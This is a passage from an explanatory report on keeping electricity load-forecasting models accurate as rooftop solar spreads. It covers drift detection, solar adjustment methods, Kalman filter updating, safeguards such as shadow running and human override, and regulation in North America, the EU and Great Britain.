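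At the lowest sensitivity, three homes never triggered an alarm, yet daily updating reduced their models' errors by 14% to 46%. The absence of an alarm is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot be improved. Some of the benefit may come from having more data, since each model started with about ten months' worth.

Updating a model only when an alarm went off saved computing time. For the home with the most alarms, updating daily for 58 days cost €15.93, while updating after alarms cost between €5.96 and €8.45. The saving matters to a company with thousands of local models, but much less to a system operator with a single regional forecast.

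Retraining after an alarm can also make a model worse. Derzsi and colleagues tested four detectors on 35 heating and ventilation devices in 14 German buildings. Each alarm triggered retraining on the data collected since the previous alarm. With the ADWIN detector, the average error of random forest models fell by 26% for air-handling units and 6% for boilers, but the error of simple neural networks rose by 27% for boilers. The boiler models were already fairly accurate, so there was less to gain from replacing them. Derzsi and colleagues concluded that the timing of retraining mattered more than its frequency.

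Benchmark data suggest that some alarms call for no retraining at all. Kwak, Jung and Park (2026), in *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting*, compared retraining policies on eight public datasets. One contains 321 hourly electricity series, on which a simple linear model had these errors:

| Policy | Retrainings | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
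| Never retrain | 0 | 0.1963 |
| Fixed schedule | 25 | 0.1957 |
| ADWIN alarms | 6 | 0.1963 |
| KSWIN alarms | 50 | 0.1963 |

Retraining fifty times in response to KSWIN alarms did not reduce the error, and retraining on a schedule reduced it by only 0.3%. Kwak and colleagues propose triggering retraining with a small model that uses recent forecast errors to predict whether errors are about to rise. This method ranked best on average across the eight datasets for each of three kinds of forecasting model, but on the electricity data its error with the linear model was 0.1962, slightly worse than with scheduled retraining.

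*Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), a study from outside the energy industry, favours alarms more clearly. It forecast demand for computing capacity at a company that retrained its models monthly. Retraining only after an alarm took less time and usually had little effect on accuracy, although the monthly schedule was sometimes better.

In the invented system, scheduled refits work better for a slowly growing bias, and an alarm works better for a sudden one. Suppose the operator refits the model every 30 days and each refit removes the whole bias. A bias that grows by 2 MW a day then never exceeds 60 MW, and S never exceeds 30 MW, so the schedule corrects the model long before the test would raise an alarm. But if a bias of 150 MW appears the day after a refit, it stays until the next refit, about a month later, while the test detects it on day 6. Both results assume that each refit removes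 the whole bias, which it will not do if most of the training data come from years with fewer solar panels.

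## How are out-of-date forecasting models corrected?

Operators can add estimates of hidden solar output to the forecasting method, or they can let the model adjust itself as new errors come in. Adding solar estimates works when the operator knows about the change and can measure it. Self-adjustment also works for changes nobody has identified, but only after they have caused errors.

### Three ways to account for hidden solar

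Monforte and colleagues tested three repairs on CAISO's load models, whose forecasts were too high on clear days and too low on cloudy ones. An invented system shows how each repair works. Its operator fitted a model when midday solar output averaged 2,000 MW, and the model forecasts a load of 18,000 MW every day. Solar capacity has since doubled. On a clear day, customers use 20,000 MW and their panels produce 6,000 MW, so measured load is 14,000 MW, which is 4,000 MW below the forecast.

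Error correction keeps the old model and adjusts its forecast afterwards. Many system operators tried this first. The old model already reflects average solar output in its training data, so the operator subtracts only the difference from that average:

corrected forecast = old forecast − (Ŝ − S̄),

where Ŝ is the solar output expected for the day and S̄ the average in the training data. With a perfect solar estimate, the result is 18,000 − (6,000 − 2,000) = 14,000 MW. Subtracting the full 6,000 MW would count the first 2,000 MW twice. On a cloudy day with 1,000 MW of solar output, the same formula raises the forecast to 19,000 MW, which is also correct.

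Hour-ahead forecasts need a different correction because they start from recent measured load, which already reflects current solar output. The operator corrects only for the expected change in solar output. If clouds are about to cut output by 500 MW, the operator raises the load forecast by 500 MW.

Reconstitution changes the training data instead of the forecast. The operator adds estimated past solar output back to measured load, fits the model to the total, and then subtracts forecast solar output from the model's prediction. In the invented system, the reconstituted load is 20,000 MW on every training day, so the forecast for the clear day is 20,000 − 6,000 = 14,000 MW. The panels also no longer distort what the model learns about how temperature affects consumption.

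In the direct-input method, estimated solar output becomes another variable in the regression, and the fitting procedure sets its weight. If the data are good, the weight is −1 and the forecast is again 14,000 MW.

The methods give different results when the solar estimates are incomplete. Suppose the estimates cover 80% of solar output, both in the training data and on the clear day. Reconstituted load then averages 18,000 + 1,600 = 19,600 MW in training, and the forecast is 19,600 − 4,800 = 14,800 MW. Error correction gives the same figure. Direct input can do better, because the fitted weight becomes −1.25 and makes up for the missing fifth. This works only while the missing share stays the same:

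| Share of solar output covered by the estimates | Error correction | Reconstitution | Direct input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14,000 MW | 14,000 MW | 14,000 MW |
| 80% in training and now | 14,800 MW | 14,800 MW | 14,000 MW |
| 80% in training, 60% now | 16,000 MW | 16,000 MW | 15,500 MW |

The fitted weight can also be wrong. In CAISO's models, the weight on morning solar output was only about −0.5, possibly because sunny weather also increases air conditioning. With that weight, the invented system's model would subtract only half of the extra 4,000 MW on the clear day and forecast 16,000 MW. Installing new panels does not add air conditioners, so the right weight for their output is close to −1 unless their owners start using more electricity.

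### What the Californian simulations found

The team simulated forecasts from January 2012 to June 2015 and drew its main conclusions from the first half of 2015, when California had the most solar panels. It compared Clean Power Research's simulations of the panels' output, which used satellite data, with a simpler estimate based on total solar capacity and hourly cloud cover at weather stations.

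All the simulations used observed weather instead of weather forecasts. They therefore show how well each repair handles solar output when the weather forecast is perfect, and an operator should expect smaller gains in practice.

The best method depended on how far ahead the forecast looked, and on the area:

| Area | Up to 4 hours ahead | 5 to 6 hours ahead | 12 to 24 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
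| CAISO total | Direct input | Mixed results | Reconstitution |
| Pacific Gas & Electric, Bay Area | Direct input | Error correction | Unadjusted model |
| Pacific Gas & Electric, elsewhere | Direct input | Error correction | Unadjusted model |
| Southern California Edison, coastal | Direct input, from 1 hour | Direct input | Error correction or reconstitution |
| Southern California Edison, inland | Direct input, from 1 hour | Direct input | Error correction or reconstitution |
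| San Diego Gas & Electric | Direct input | Direct input | Direct input |

Direct input probably works well at short range because recent load readings already contain most of the information about solar output. Giving an imperfect solar estimate its full weight of −1 then adds noise, whereas a fitted weight can be closer to zero. When forecasting a day ahead, the model has no such recent readings.

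The adjustments did not always help. For forecasts 12 to 24 hours ahead, the unadjusted model was more accurate on average in both Pacific Gas & Electric areas, although error correction reduced the spread of errors in the Bay Area. In Edison's coastal area, the unadjusted model was also better for forecasts less than an hour ahead.

Where the corrections helped, they usually reduced the error by a few per cent. A 5% reduction, for example, turns an error of 2.0% into 1.9%. Monforte and colleagues put the potential saving at about $2 million a year. At their assumed price of $9 per MWh, that is the cost of about 25 MW of regulation, or 0.1% of CAISO's average load, in every hour of the year.

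Clean Power Research's solar estimates generally gave better results than the cloud-cover method, but even cloud-cover estimates could be better than none. Itron, which built the load models, and Clean Power Research, which sells solar estimates, both had an interest in the outcome.

The team recommended combining direct input for the next few hours with reconstitution for longer forecasts. Clean Power Research reports that 30-minute-ahead forecasts had smaller errors when they included hidden solar, under all sky conditions but especially in the morning. CAISO decided to add solar forecasts for each zone to its hour-ahead and day-ahead models in 2016. Operators in New York, New England, Ontario and Australia have since adopted some version of the approach.

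By May 2021 New England was using all three methods, according to Fontaine. Forecasters corrected errors by judgement, checking the expected cloud cover as they blended several models and then adding or subtracting load. They could leave the forecast for a partly cloudy day unadjusted because some of the models had already learned the average effect of solar. Other models took solar output as an input or used reconstituted load. Fontaine rated the load models as mostly good and the cloud forecasts as weaker, and none of the three methods can correct a wrong cloud forecast.

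Some models may not need a separate solar forecast. According to *Blending distributed photovoltaic and demand load forecasts* (2017), a load model that uses the same weather and solar inputs as a solar forecast accounts for rooftop solar implicitly while capacity is steady. A separate forecast may become important when capacity grows quickly. The earlier formula for measured load also implies that a model with a sunshine input becomes inaccurate only once capacity changes.

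### Where the solar estimates come from

Clean Power Research calculated California's rooftop solar output by simulating each system it knew about and adding up the results. The simulations used each system's location, tilt, direction and equipment, along with satellite data on the sunshine in each square kilometre every half-hour. The company then scaled up the total to cover the systems for which it had no details.

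The company had usable details for less than half of the systems, but its scaling factors for November 2015 imply that this minority accounted for about 72% of capacity. Coverage varied by area, so the company multiplied its simulated output by 1.20 on Edison's coast and by 1.67 in San Diego, where it had details for only about 253 MW of the 422 MW of panels.

Even total capacity was hard to establish. Utility records contained duplicates and gaps, and a market research firm published only quarterly figures for the whole state. In July 2015, California's utility regulator began publishing a monthly register. Clean Power Research projected capacity using growth over the latest two months, and updated the projection automatically when a new register appeared.

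The company also tested how much detail the estimates need. It simulated 34,562 systems individually for 2014, then replaced them with simpler groups and measured the difference:

| Simplification | Average difference from the full simulation |
|---|---|
| Squares of 10 km, many panel directions | 1.1% |
| Postal areas, several panel directions | 2.2% to 2.4% |
| Postal areas, one panel direction | 6.6% |
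| One location for all systems | 10.1% to 10.7% |

A register that locates panels only by postal area can therefore support a fairly detailed estimate if it also records the direction they face, but California's register usually did not. The percentages compare one simulation with another, so they do not show how closely the full simulation matched the panels' real output.

Live readings from a sample of panels could improve the estimates. In one trial, Itron supplied readings from about 30 systems in the Bay Area. The readings typically took 20 minutes to reach the forecasting software. They slightly improved forecasts for those systems, but only up to three hours ahead. The trial ended after about a month, when the mobile network stopped supporting the modems. Clean Power Research could not say how many systems a statewide scheme would need, or whether the improvement would justify the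 cost.

Household meters are another possible source, using models like those that Zheng and Wang tested in Sydney.

### When capacity grows unevenly

Scaling up the known systems assumes that new panels go to the same places as old ones. In the earlier example of a coast and an inland area, all the new panels went inland, so scaling overestimated solar output when the coast was sunny and the interior cloudy.

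SolarBoost, which Geng and Gu developed with colleagues at Alibaba, estimates a separate capacity for each small square of the map. Its forecast of total solar output is

Ŷ = Σ cᵢ f(xᵢ),

where cᵢ is the capacity in square i, xᵢ the weather there, and f the output per unit of capacity, which is the same function everywhere.

A single total can reveal local capacities because the weather varies from day to day. Suppose output per megawatt is 0.8 on the coast and 0.2 inland on Monday, and 0.3 and 0.7 on Tuesday. Total output is 2,800 MW on Monday and 4,800 MW on Tuesday:

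0.8c₁ + 0.2c₂ = 2,800

0.3c₁ + 0.7c₂ = 4,800.

The only solution is 2,000 MW on the coast and 6,000 MW inland. If both places always had the same weather, the two capacities would be impossible to separate, but the forecast would not depend on the split.

In practice f is also unknown, so SolarBoost alternates between two steps. It first holds the capacities fixed and adds to f a small decision tree that reduces the forecast error. It then holds f fixed and re-estimates the capacities, with a penalty on abrupt changes. The estimated capacities also reflect differences in the age and type of panels.

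Geng and Gu trained the SolarBoost method on data from five cities in eastern China, from January 2020 to August 2024, and tested it on September 2024. Its error was lower than that of the best alternative in all five cities, by 3% to 14%, but one month is a short test.

A province in eastern China has used SolarBoost since October 2024. The province has 37,000 MW of distributed solar, about a tenth of China's total that year. Before then, experienced staff made the forecasts by hand. Geng and Gu report that the typical error fell from 4.3% to 3.7%, and that better forecasts avoided 63.9 million kWh of curtailment in 90 days, worth $0.41 million. These are the developers' own figures for one autumn and winter.

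SolarBoost needs solar output as an input, and smart meters in the province record it separately from consumption. An operator with only net readings, which combine the two, would have to estimate solar output before using SolarBoost.

### How a model updates itself

A Kalman filter corrects a model's parameters after each new observation. It makes larger corrections when the parameters are more uncertain relative to the ordinary randomness in the data.

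Suppose the invented system's model now has a sunshine input, but still assumes a solar capacity of 4,000 MW when the true figure is 8,000 MW. The operator thinks the capacity figure is typically wrong by 800 MW, and that other causes typically make the forecast wrong by 600 MW. On a clear day each megawatt of capacity produces 0.75 MW. The filter then works as follows:

1. It forecasts the load as 20,000 − 0.75 × 4,000 = 17,000 MW.
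2. It compares this with the measured load of 14,000 MW. The forecast was 3,000 MW too high.
3. It calculates how much of the error to blame on the capacity figure. An uncertainty of 800 MW in capacity makes the forecast uncertain by 0.75 × 800 = 600 MW, the same as the other causes, so the share is 600² / (600² + 600²) = 50%.
4. It corrects the capacity. Half the error is 1,500 MW of solar output, which takes 1,500 / 0.75 = 2,000 MW of panels, so the new estimate is 6,000 MW.
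5. It halves the variance of the capacity figure, from 640,000 to 320,000, because it has learned something. It then adds an amount Q to allow for real changes before the next observation.

Q controls how fast the filter adapts. If Q is zero, the filter treats capacity as constant and trusts its own estimate more each day. If Q is 320,000, the variance returns to its starting value and the filter keeps correcting half of each error:

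| Clear days observed | Estimated capacity, Q = 0 | Estimated capacity, Q = 320,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 MW | 4,000 MW |
| 1 | 6,000 MW | 6,000 MW |
| 2 | 6,667 MW | 7,000 MW |
| 3 | 7,000 MW | 7,500 MW |

The filter adjusts its capacity estimate only slightly when solar panels produce little power. If the first day were cloudy, with an output of 0.125 MW per megawatt of capacity, the filter would attribute less than 3% of the error to capacity and raise its estimate only to 4,108 MW. At night it would not change the estimate at all.

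Forecasting models have many more numbers to estimate than this. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) uses a generalised additive model, which adds up separate curves for the effects of temperature, time of year and other inputs. It keeps the curve shapes fitted to years of data and uses the filter to adjust only the weight given to each curve. With so few numbers to estimate, the model can react quickly to a change.

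Updating also takes little computing. In the British work described earlier, de Vilmarest and colleagues found that running the filter through the whole dataset took less than fitting the original model once. Choosing Q takes longer, but they did it only once, whereas daily refitting repeats the full calculation each time.

### Weighting several models by recent accuracy

An operator can also run several models and change how much each one counts. The combined forecast is

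ŷ = Σ pⱼ ŷⱼ,

where ŷⱼ is the forecast of model j and pⱼ its weight. A simple scheme makes the weights inversely proportional to recent mean squared error. If one model has typical errors of 1,000 MW and another of 500 MW, their weights are 20% and 80%. More elaborate schemes raise the weight of any model that would have improved the combined forecast.

A model with large errors can still be useful in a combined forecast if its errors have the opposite sign to the other models' errors. But when the weights are positive and add up to one, the combined forecast lies between the lowest and highest individual forecasts. If the invented system's models forecast 16,000, 17,000 and 18,000 MW for the clear day, no such weighting can produce the correct 14,000 MW.

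### The French lockdown of 2020

Electricity demand changed suddenly during the lockdowns of spring 2020, which severely tested self-updating models. In France, a generalised additive model's load forecasting error rose from around 1% to around 5% in the first weeks of lockdown, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand. Decentralisation did not cause the change in demand, so the episode shows how fast self-updating models adapt but not how well they follow the growth of rooftop solar.

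Obst and colleagues trained models on data from 2012 to August 2019, then compared ways of updating them. They used observed temperatures, which removes errors in the weather forecast. The average percentage errors were:

| Method | Before lockdown | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updating | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, Q = 0 | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Kalman filter, Q above zero | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
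| Same filter, told when lockdown began | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Weighted combination of models | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

With its process noise covariance, Q, set to zero, the Kalman filter was almost useless in the first month of lockdown, because years of stable data had made its uncertainty estimate too small. Increasing that estimate on the day lockdown began improved the filter most. An operator can do the same when it knows the date of a change, such as a new tariff or a long outage, but not when nobody has noticed the change.

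The combination included a model that treated every day as a Saturday. On its own, this model was poor, with an error of 6.09% in the first month. But it forecast too little load while the others forecast too much, and adding it cut the combined error from 3.01% to 2.54%. In the following weeks, it made the combination slightly worse.

Updating could not help on the first day, when no French lockdown data existed, so Obst and colleagues used data from Italy, where lockdown had begun a week earlier. Over the first two days, the model adjusted with Italian data had a typical error of 1,984 MW, against 3,005 MW for the model without updating. But Italian demand later recovered faster than French demand. In the final seven weeks, the model adjusted with Italian data alone had an error of 6.09%, almost twice that of the model without updating. Also adjusting it with French data reduced the error.

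An operator whose region has few rooftop panels might similarly borrow data from a region that has many. The French result suggests replacing the borrowed data with local observations as soon as possible.

### Tests on net load and on recent data

The tests closest to decentralisation use British net load, which includes the effect of local solar and wind. De Vilmarest and colleagues report that updating the models substantially improved forecasts for the 14 British regions and for seven large American cities. When the team removed solar and wind capacity from the British model's inputs, accuracy fell less with updating than without it. A self-updating model can therefore make up for some of the gaps in a capacity register, probably because it can adjust how strongly weather affects its forecasts as capacity grows.

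The same work updates the range of uncertainty around each forecast. Operators need this range to set reserves, which in Great Britain are meant to suffice in all but four hours a year. For a limit that load should exceed 1% of the time, the procedure raises the limit by 99 MW each time load exceeds it and lowers it by 1 MW each time load stays below. The rises and falls balance when load exceeds the limit once in 100 observations. Larger steps would adapt the limit faster but make it less steady, so the team ran several step sizes together and weighted them by recent accuracy.

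A more recent French model combines a self-updating filter with forecasts from several weather services. The filter also adjusts its own Q as it runs, so nobody has to fix the speed of adaptation in advance. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models for Adaptive Probabilistic Electricity Load Forecasting* (de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey, 2026) tests the model on France's national load in 2023 and 2024. Two of the three researchers work for the companies that run the country's transmission and main distribution networks.

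The typical errors 24 hours ahead were:

| Weather input | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single weather forecast | 1,112 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Equal weights | 1,097 MW | 957 MW |
| Fixed weights, chosen on 2021–2022 data | 1,085 MW | 961 MW |
| Weights that follow recent accuracy | 1,090 MW | 958 MW |

Combining the weather forecasts reduced the error by up to about 4%, but basing the weights on recent accuracy was hardly better than using equal weights. Changing the weights is most useful when one model suddenly becomes much better than the others, as happened during the lockdown. All the versions in the table update themselves, so the results do not measure the benefit of updating.

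The team used only two years of data to choose the fixed weights because the weather services had changed their methods. Such changes are another source of distribution shift, since a forecast of 20 degrees from the current version of a weather model may have a different typical error from one made five years ago.

### Fast adaptation, noise and rare weather

Fast updating also reacts to random errors. Suppose the invented system's capacity estimate is correct, and an unrelated error of 600 MW occurs on a clear day. The filter with Q at 320,000 adjusts its solar capacity estimate to account for half of the error, so its next clear-day forecast is wrong by 300 MW. If the same error occurs after nine clear days of updates with Q at zero, the next forecast is wrong by only about 55 MW. But when capacity doubles, the filter with Q at zero is still 400 MW short after nine clear days, while the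 faster filter is almost exactly right.

Updating can make forecasts worse if the model lacks an important input, because a temporary change in the weather is then corrected for as if it were permanent. For example, if the original model, which has no sunshine input, corrects half of each day's error, its forecast settles close to 14,000 MW after a long run of clear days. On the first cloudy day the load is 19,000 MW, so the forecast is 5,000 MW too low. Without updating, the model would still have forecast 18,000 MW and been only 1,000 MW too low.

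Models that give old data less weight can also lose what they learned from rare weather. Obst and colleagues tested a method that gives an observation from n days ago a weight of e^(−μn), where a larger μ reduces the weight faster. If the weight halves every 30 days, data from a heatwave a year ago count about 1/4,600 as much as yesterday's data. If it halves every year, the heatwave data still count half as much, but the model takes about a year to absorb half the effect of new solar panels.

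Keeping the shapes of the weather effects protects some of this knowledge, but a wrong multiplier can still distort a forecast for extreme weather. Suppose heating adds 400 MW on a mild day and 8,000 MW in a cold snap. If load on a mild day falls by 100 MW for some other reason and the model attributes the drop to heating, it cuts its estimate of the heating effect by a quarter. Its forecast for the cold snap is then 2,000 MW too low. A Kalman filter makes this less likely because it attributes little of an error to an input that is having little effect, as it does with solar on a cloudy day.

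*Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) warns that updating a model can be unreliable during extreme events, when useful examples are scarce, meter readings may arrive late and rapid updates can be unstable. A heatwave may end before the model has learned from it. Updating also cannot teach a model a pattern that has never occurred, such as demand during the first cold snap after thousands of homes install heat pumps.

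### Which repair suits which shift

Once capacity is among the inputs, growth in rooftop solar is a covariate shift, and the operator can correct for it in advance if the register is good. Changes in how people use electricity are usually concept shifts that no register records, so the model has to learn them from its errors:

| Change | Suitable repair | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in registered rooftop solar | Direct input for the next few hours, reconstitution for the next day | Incomplete registers |
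| Solar growth concentrated in a few districts | Separate capacity estimates for each district | Needs solar output that is metered or well estimated |
| Gradual change with no known cause | Kalman filter with Q above zero | Always lags behind the change |
| Sudden change on a known date | Kalman filter with extra uncertainty on that date | Poor forecasts for the first few days |
| Customers moved to another substation | Move the same load between the two forecasts | Needs a record of the switching |

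Operators can combine these repairs, but they may then correct the same error twice. Suppose the invented system's register covers only 80% of panels, and a Kalman filter has learned to multiply the solar estimate by 1.25 to compensate. If the operator then adds the missing panels to the register, the model subtracts 1.25 × 6,000 = 7,500 MW on the clear day and forecasts 12,500 MW, which is 1,500 MW too low. The operator needs to reset the multiplier whenever it corrects the register.

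## What safeguards limit the harm while a model is wrong?

A model keeps giving wrong answers until someone notices and corrects it. Operators can limit the harm with tests before use, a trial period in which the model has no control, physical checks on each output, extra reserves, human override and a return to a conventional method. Each lets some errors through. Several also share the model's weakness, because the simulators and rules may be based only on the old grid, and the people involved may have worked only with it.

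### Tests on simulated future grids

Before deploying a model, an operator can test it on simulated future grid conditions. To test a load forecast, the operator takes past measured load and subtracts the estimated output of the solar panels it expects customers to add over the next few years. It then runs the model on the original weather data and compares the forecasts with the adjusted load. To test a learned dispatch model, the operator compares its outputs with a conventional solver's solutions, which serve as the correct answers.

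Such a test catches failures caused by foreseeable changes. It would reveal a load model with no input for solar capacity, or a dispatch model that overloads a line once the line's limit binds. The benchmark in which a plain neural network's dispatch error rose from under 1% to 78% needed only new test cases and a solver, not a live grid.

A simulation-based test misses any change that nobody thought to simulate, and it repeats any errors in the simulator. AEMO's older simulations left out rooftop solar systems that disconnect during a fault. A stability classifier could have passed every test based on those simulations and still have misclassified conditions on the real grid.

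Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2025), guidance from Great Britain's energy regulator, says that conventional systems may be fully testable but AI systems are not, partly because they depend on training data and may meet a very large range of inputs. On a changing grid, conventional systems are less testable than this suggests. A test can show that a load-shedding relay trips at the right frequency, but not whether its feeder will be drawing or exporting power when it trips.

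Ofgem also wants the assessment to reflect the possible consequences of a failure, which range from a negligible effect to a power cut. A tool that ranks maintenance jobs would therefore need less testing than one that proposes which feeders to disconnect.

### Running beside the existing tool

In shadow running, the new model receives live data and produces answers, but the operator acts only on the existing tool's output. This catches problems that may not show up in prepared test data, such as late meter readings or a broken weather feed. It also tests the model on the real grid instead of a simulated one.

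A trial covers only the conditions that occur while it lasts. One that runs from October to February misses the mild, sunny spring middays when solar lowers New England's load most. A full-year trial covers every season but not the panels that customers install afterwards.

Agreement between the two tools is weak evidence that either is right. If both rely on the same years of data, both may forecast too much load on a sunny day. The operator should therefore compare each forecast with the actual load. For dispatch, the operator has to simulate the result, because nobody ran the plants as the new model proposed.

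Shadow running also can't show how customers will react to the model. In the earlier example of batteries that overreact to a load forecast, the problem would begin only once the operator started acting on the new model. Acting on it in one small area first would limit the damage.

PJM's experience shows that a good trial is not enough if nobody is available to maintain the model afterwards. Walter and colleagues advise managers to set checkpoints during each experiment and ask whether the company has the staff and procedures to act on the results.

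### Physical checks on each output

The operator can calculate the flows that a proposed dispatch would produce and compare them with the limits of the lines and generators. This check works even if nobody knows why the model is wrong. In the two-node example, it would show 120 MW on a 100 MW line whether the cause was new solar, a coding mistake or a bad sensor. The operator can then correct or reject the dispatch.

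The check fails if its own data are wrong, for example when a fault has halved a line's limit but the records still show the old figure. It also passes a dispatch that is safe but needlessly expensive. It doesn't detect unfairness either. In the two-district example, it would allow district B to be disconnected in all ten emergencies, because doing so breaks no physical limit.

Load forecasts allow only a looser check, that the figure lies within a plausible range. A range based on the old grid can reject correct answers. Software that treats negative load as a meter fault would discard an accurate forecast that a district will export power. A safer lower limit is

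lowest plausible load = lowest underlying demand − installed solar capacity,

which falls as customers add panels, provided the register of panels is up to date.

Stability classifiers are the hardest to check. A "stable" label contains no flows to recalculate, so the only full check is the slow simulation that the classifier was meant to replace. The operator should simulate the cases that the classifier rates as nearly unstable, along with some chosen at random, because an out-of-date classifier may rate a dangerous case as comfortably safe.

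### Reserves when uncertainty is high

Reserves can cover a forecast error whatever its cause, so they protect customers from mistakes that all the earlier checks missed. A simple way to set them is from recent errors. If the residuals average zero and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a reserve of

R = 1.64σ

is enough on 95% of days.

Suppose an operator calculates σ from the last 90 days. In winter σ is 400 MW, so the operator holds 656 MW. At the start of spring, stronger sun on a larger number of panels doubles the typical error, and the true σ becomes 800 MW:

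| Days since the change | σ over the last 90 days | Reserve | Chance that the reserve is too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 MW | 656 MW | 21% |
| 45 | 632 MW | 1,037 MW | 10% |
| 90 | 800 MW | 1,312 MW | 5% |

At first the reserve is too small about four times as often as the operator intended. It reaches the right level only after 90 days, when spring is ending and the errors may soon change again. If the errors kept growing, the reserve would stay too small. A shorter window reacts faster, but an estimate of σ from ten days of data is unreliable.

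The operator could instead start from the errors of the previous spring. If σ was 640 MW then and solar capacity has since grown by a quarter, scaling σ up to match gives 800 MW on the first day. This assumes that nearly all the error comes from solar and grows in proportion to capacity. The self-adjusting limits that de Vilmarest and colleagues tested in Great Britain don't require this assumption, but they rise only after load has exceeded them.

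Reserves can't correct for power in the wrong place, because a spare generator can't help customers on the other side of an overloaded line. Large reserves can also hide a failing model, because the operator uses them to cover each error and sees no shortage. If the operator recorded how much reserve it used each day, it would be able to see the errors growing.

### Human override

People can use information that a model lacks. French experts corrected load forecasts by hand when the 2020 lockdown began, before any model had data on it. PJM's control centre employs meteorologists, reliability engineers and dispatchers. Walter and colleagues argue that human judgement is still needed in situations that are new to the models, especially emergencies.

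But human judgment also relies on past experience. A forecaster who has never seen midday load below 6,000 MW may adjust a correct forecast of 5,300 MW upward because it looks like a mistake. PJM tries to teach its staff to notice when data begin to differ from earlier patterns. More than 333 employees have spent nearly 4,000 hours on its data courses, or about 12 hours each, though the courses also cover general skills such as programming.

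People are also too slow to intervene once frequency is falling fast, so anyone who wants to override the load-shedding relays has to change beforehand which ones are armed.

An operator needs some way to judge a model's answer to override it sensibly. ERCOT reports that power engineers may hesitate to trust models whose workings they can't follow, and describes several ways to explain a model's output. One splits a forecast into the amount each input contributed, so an operator might learn that high temperature added 2,000 MW. Another shows how the output would differ if an input changed.

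These methods explain how the model produced its forecast, but the model may not match how the grid now behaves. If the model learned the effect of temperature from years with fewer solar panels, the explanation will be accurate and the forecast still wrong. The explanation helps only an operator who already suspects that the effect has changed.

Two of PJM's monitoring trials failed partly because staff had no clear way to act on what they saw. After a trader's default caused large losses, PJM built a tool to flag unusual bids in its market for financial transmission rights, contracts that protect traders against price differences between places. The market data then changed fundamentally, and some displays became inaccurate or stopped working. The volunteers who ran the tool could not keep up with the repairs. Even a correct flag showed only that a bid differed from the rest, and PJM had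 no procedure for responding.

PJM discontinued a tool that showed load anomalies moving across the map with a storm but gave operators no guidance on how to respond. An alarm that a forecasting model is out of date would need a named person to receive it and an agreed response.

### Return to a conventional method

The last safeguard is to stop using the model. Accuracy often declines gradually, so, as Walter and colleagues write, it can be hard to find the point at which an operator should switch to a backup or retrain. Drift detectors can help, but the operator also needs to know whether the backup would do better. The simplest way to find out is to keep the backup running and compare its recent errors with the model's.

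The backup must also be fast enough. It usually is for real-time dispatch, since the conventional solvers in the earlier tests finished well within a five-minute interval. It may be too slow for stability assessment, because simulating every anticipated fault can take more than an hour.

A backup that nobody has updated, such as a forecast copied from a similar past day or an old choice of load-shedding relays, may be no safer than the model. Operators therefore have to test the backup on the same future grid scenarios as the model, maintain it while it is idle, and keep staff who still know how to use it.

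### Binding duties

North America's binding rules cover reliability and security in general. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) administers the reliability standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission enforces them. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), a legal note for owners of power stations, treats it as an open question whether a violation caused by an AI decision exposes a company to the same enforcement as one caused by a person. Companies can face substantial penalties even for unintentional violations. NERC considers whether they reported the violation themselves and had a compliance programme.

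NERC's security standards could make it harder to keep a model up to date. Any system with access to the computers that control the high-voltage grid must meet strict requirements on access, vulnerability checks and change management. According to Mondaq, these may be difficult to satisfy when a company updates its models often. The self-updating forecasts in the previous section change their own parameters every day. If a company had to approve each change separately, a wrong model would stay wrong for longer. As a compromise, the company could approve the updating procedure once, limit how far each parameter may move, and record every change.

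US state regulators have only recently begun to examine AI in utility operations. In August 2026 Mondaq found no state commission that had issued guidance on the subject, and only Arizona had opened a formal inquiry, asking utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning.

New York went further on 17 September, when its Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) lists privacy, misconfigured models and fabricated information among the concerns. Distribution shift is a different problem, because a correctly configured model can still go out of date. The commission will use the reports to decide what further regulation it needs. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) notes that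 the audit covers gas and water utilities as well as electricity.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI used as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure or people's safety but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A tool that disconnects equipment to prevent damage fits that description better than an ordinary load forecast does.

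The EU AI Act comes closest to addressing distribution shift directly, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to use data suited to the setting in which the system will operate and to monitor its performance in use. Providers must also keep logs, allow for human oversight and check their data for bias. However, the Act exempts electricity systems from the fundamental-rights impact assessment required for some other high-risk uses. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed the duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

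Energy companies in Great Britain must already meet licence conditions, such as treating customers fairly and being capable of operating, and obey equality and data protection law. Ofgem considers this framework sufficient for AI at present but has not ruled out further measures.

### Advice

Ofgem's AI guidance sets out good practice and adds no licence conditions. It covers monitoring from a system's design to its decommissioning, and advises companies to revise their AI strategy after a significant change in the operating environment. Growth in rooftop solar would be a clear example. The guidance also recommends preparing response plans for AI incidents, having independent challenge within the company and considering how customers can obtain redress.

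Ofgem also warns in its guidance that AI can introduce unintentional bias and lead to direct or indirect discrimination. To check for this in load shedding, a company could record which districts lose power and how often, along with the accuracy of the model's forecasts.

The papers from ERCOT and PJM describe their own experience and plans, and NERC's 2024 white paper on machine learning in real-time operations is not a standard either. PJM's paper deals most directly with changing data. It describes how models degrade as their training data become less representative, and warns that alarms and dashboards work only if staff are free to respond. It also mentions bias, but as a cause of undesirable results in general.

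In August, EPRI (2026) announced SAFERai.power, a project to produce a shared risk framework, templates for recording evidence and an open-source tool for judging whether an AI system is ready for use. Fairness is one of the project's five criteria, and the framework is to include failure modes and levels of autonomy.

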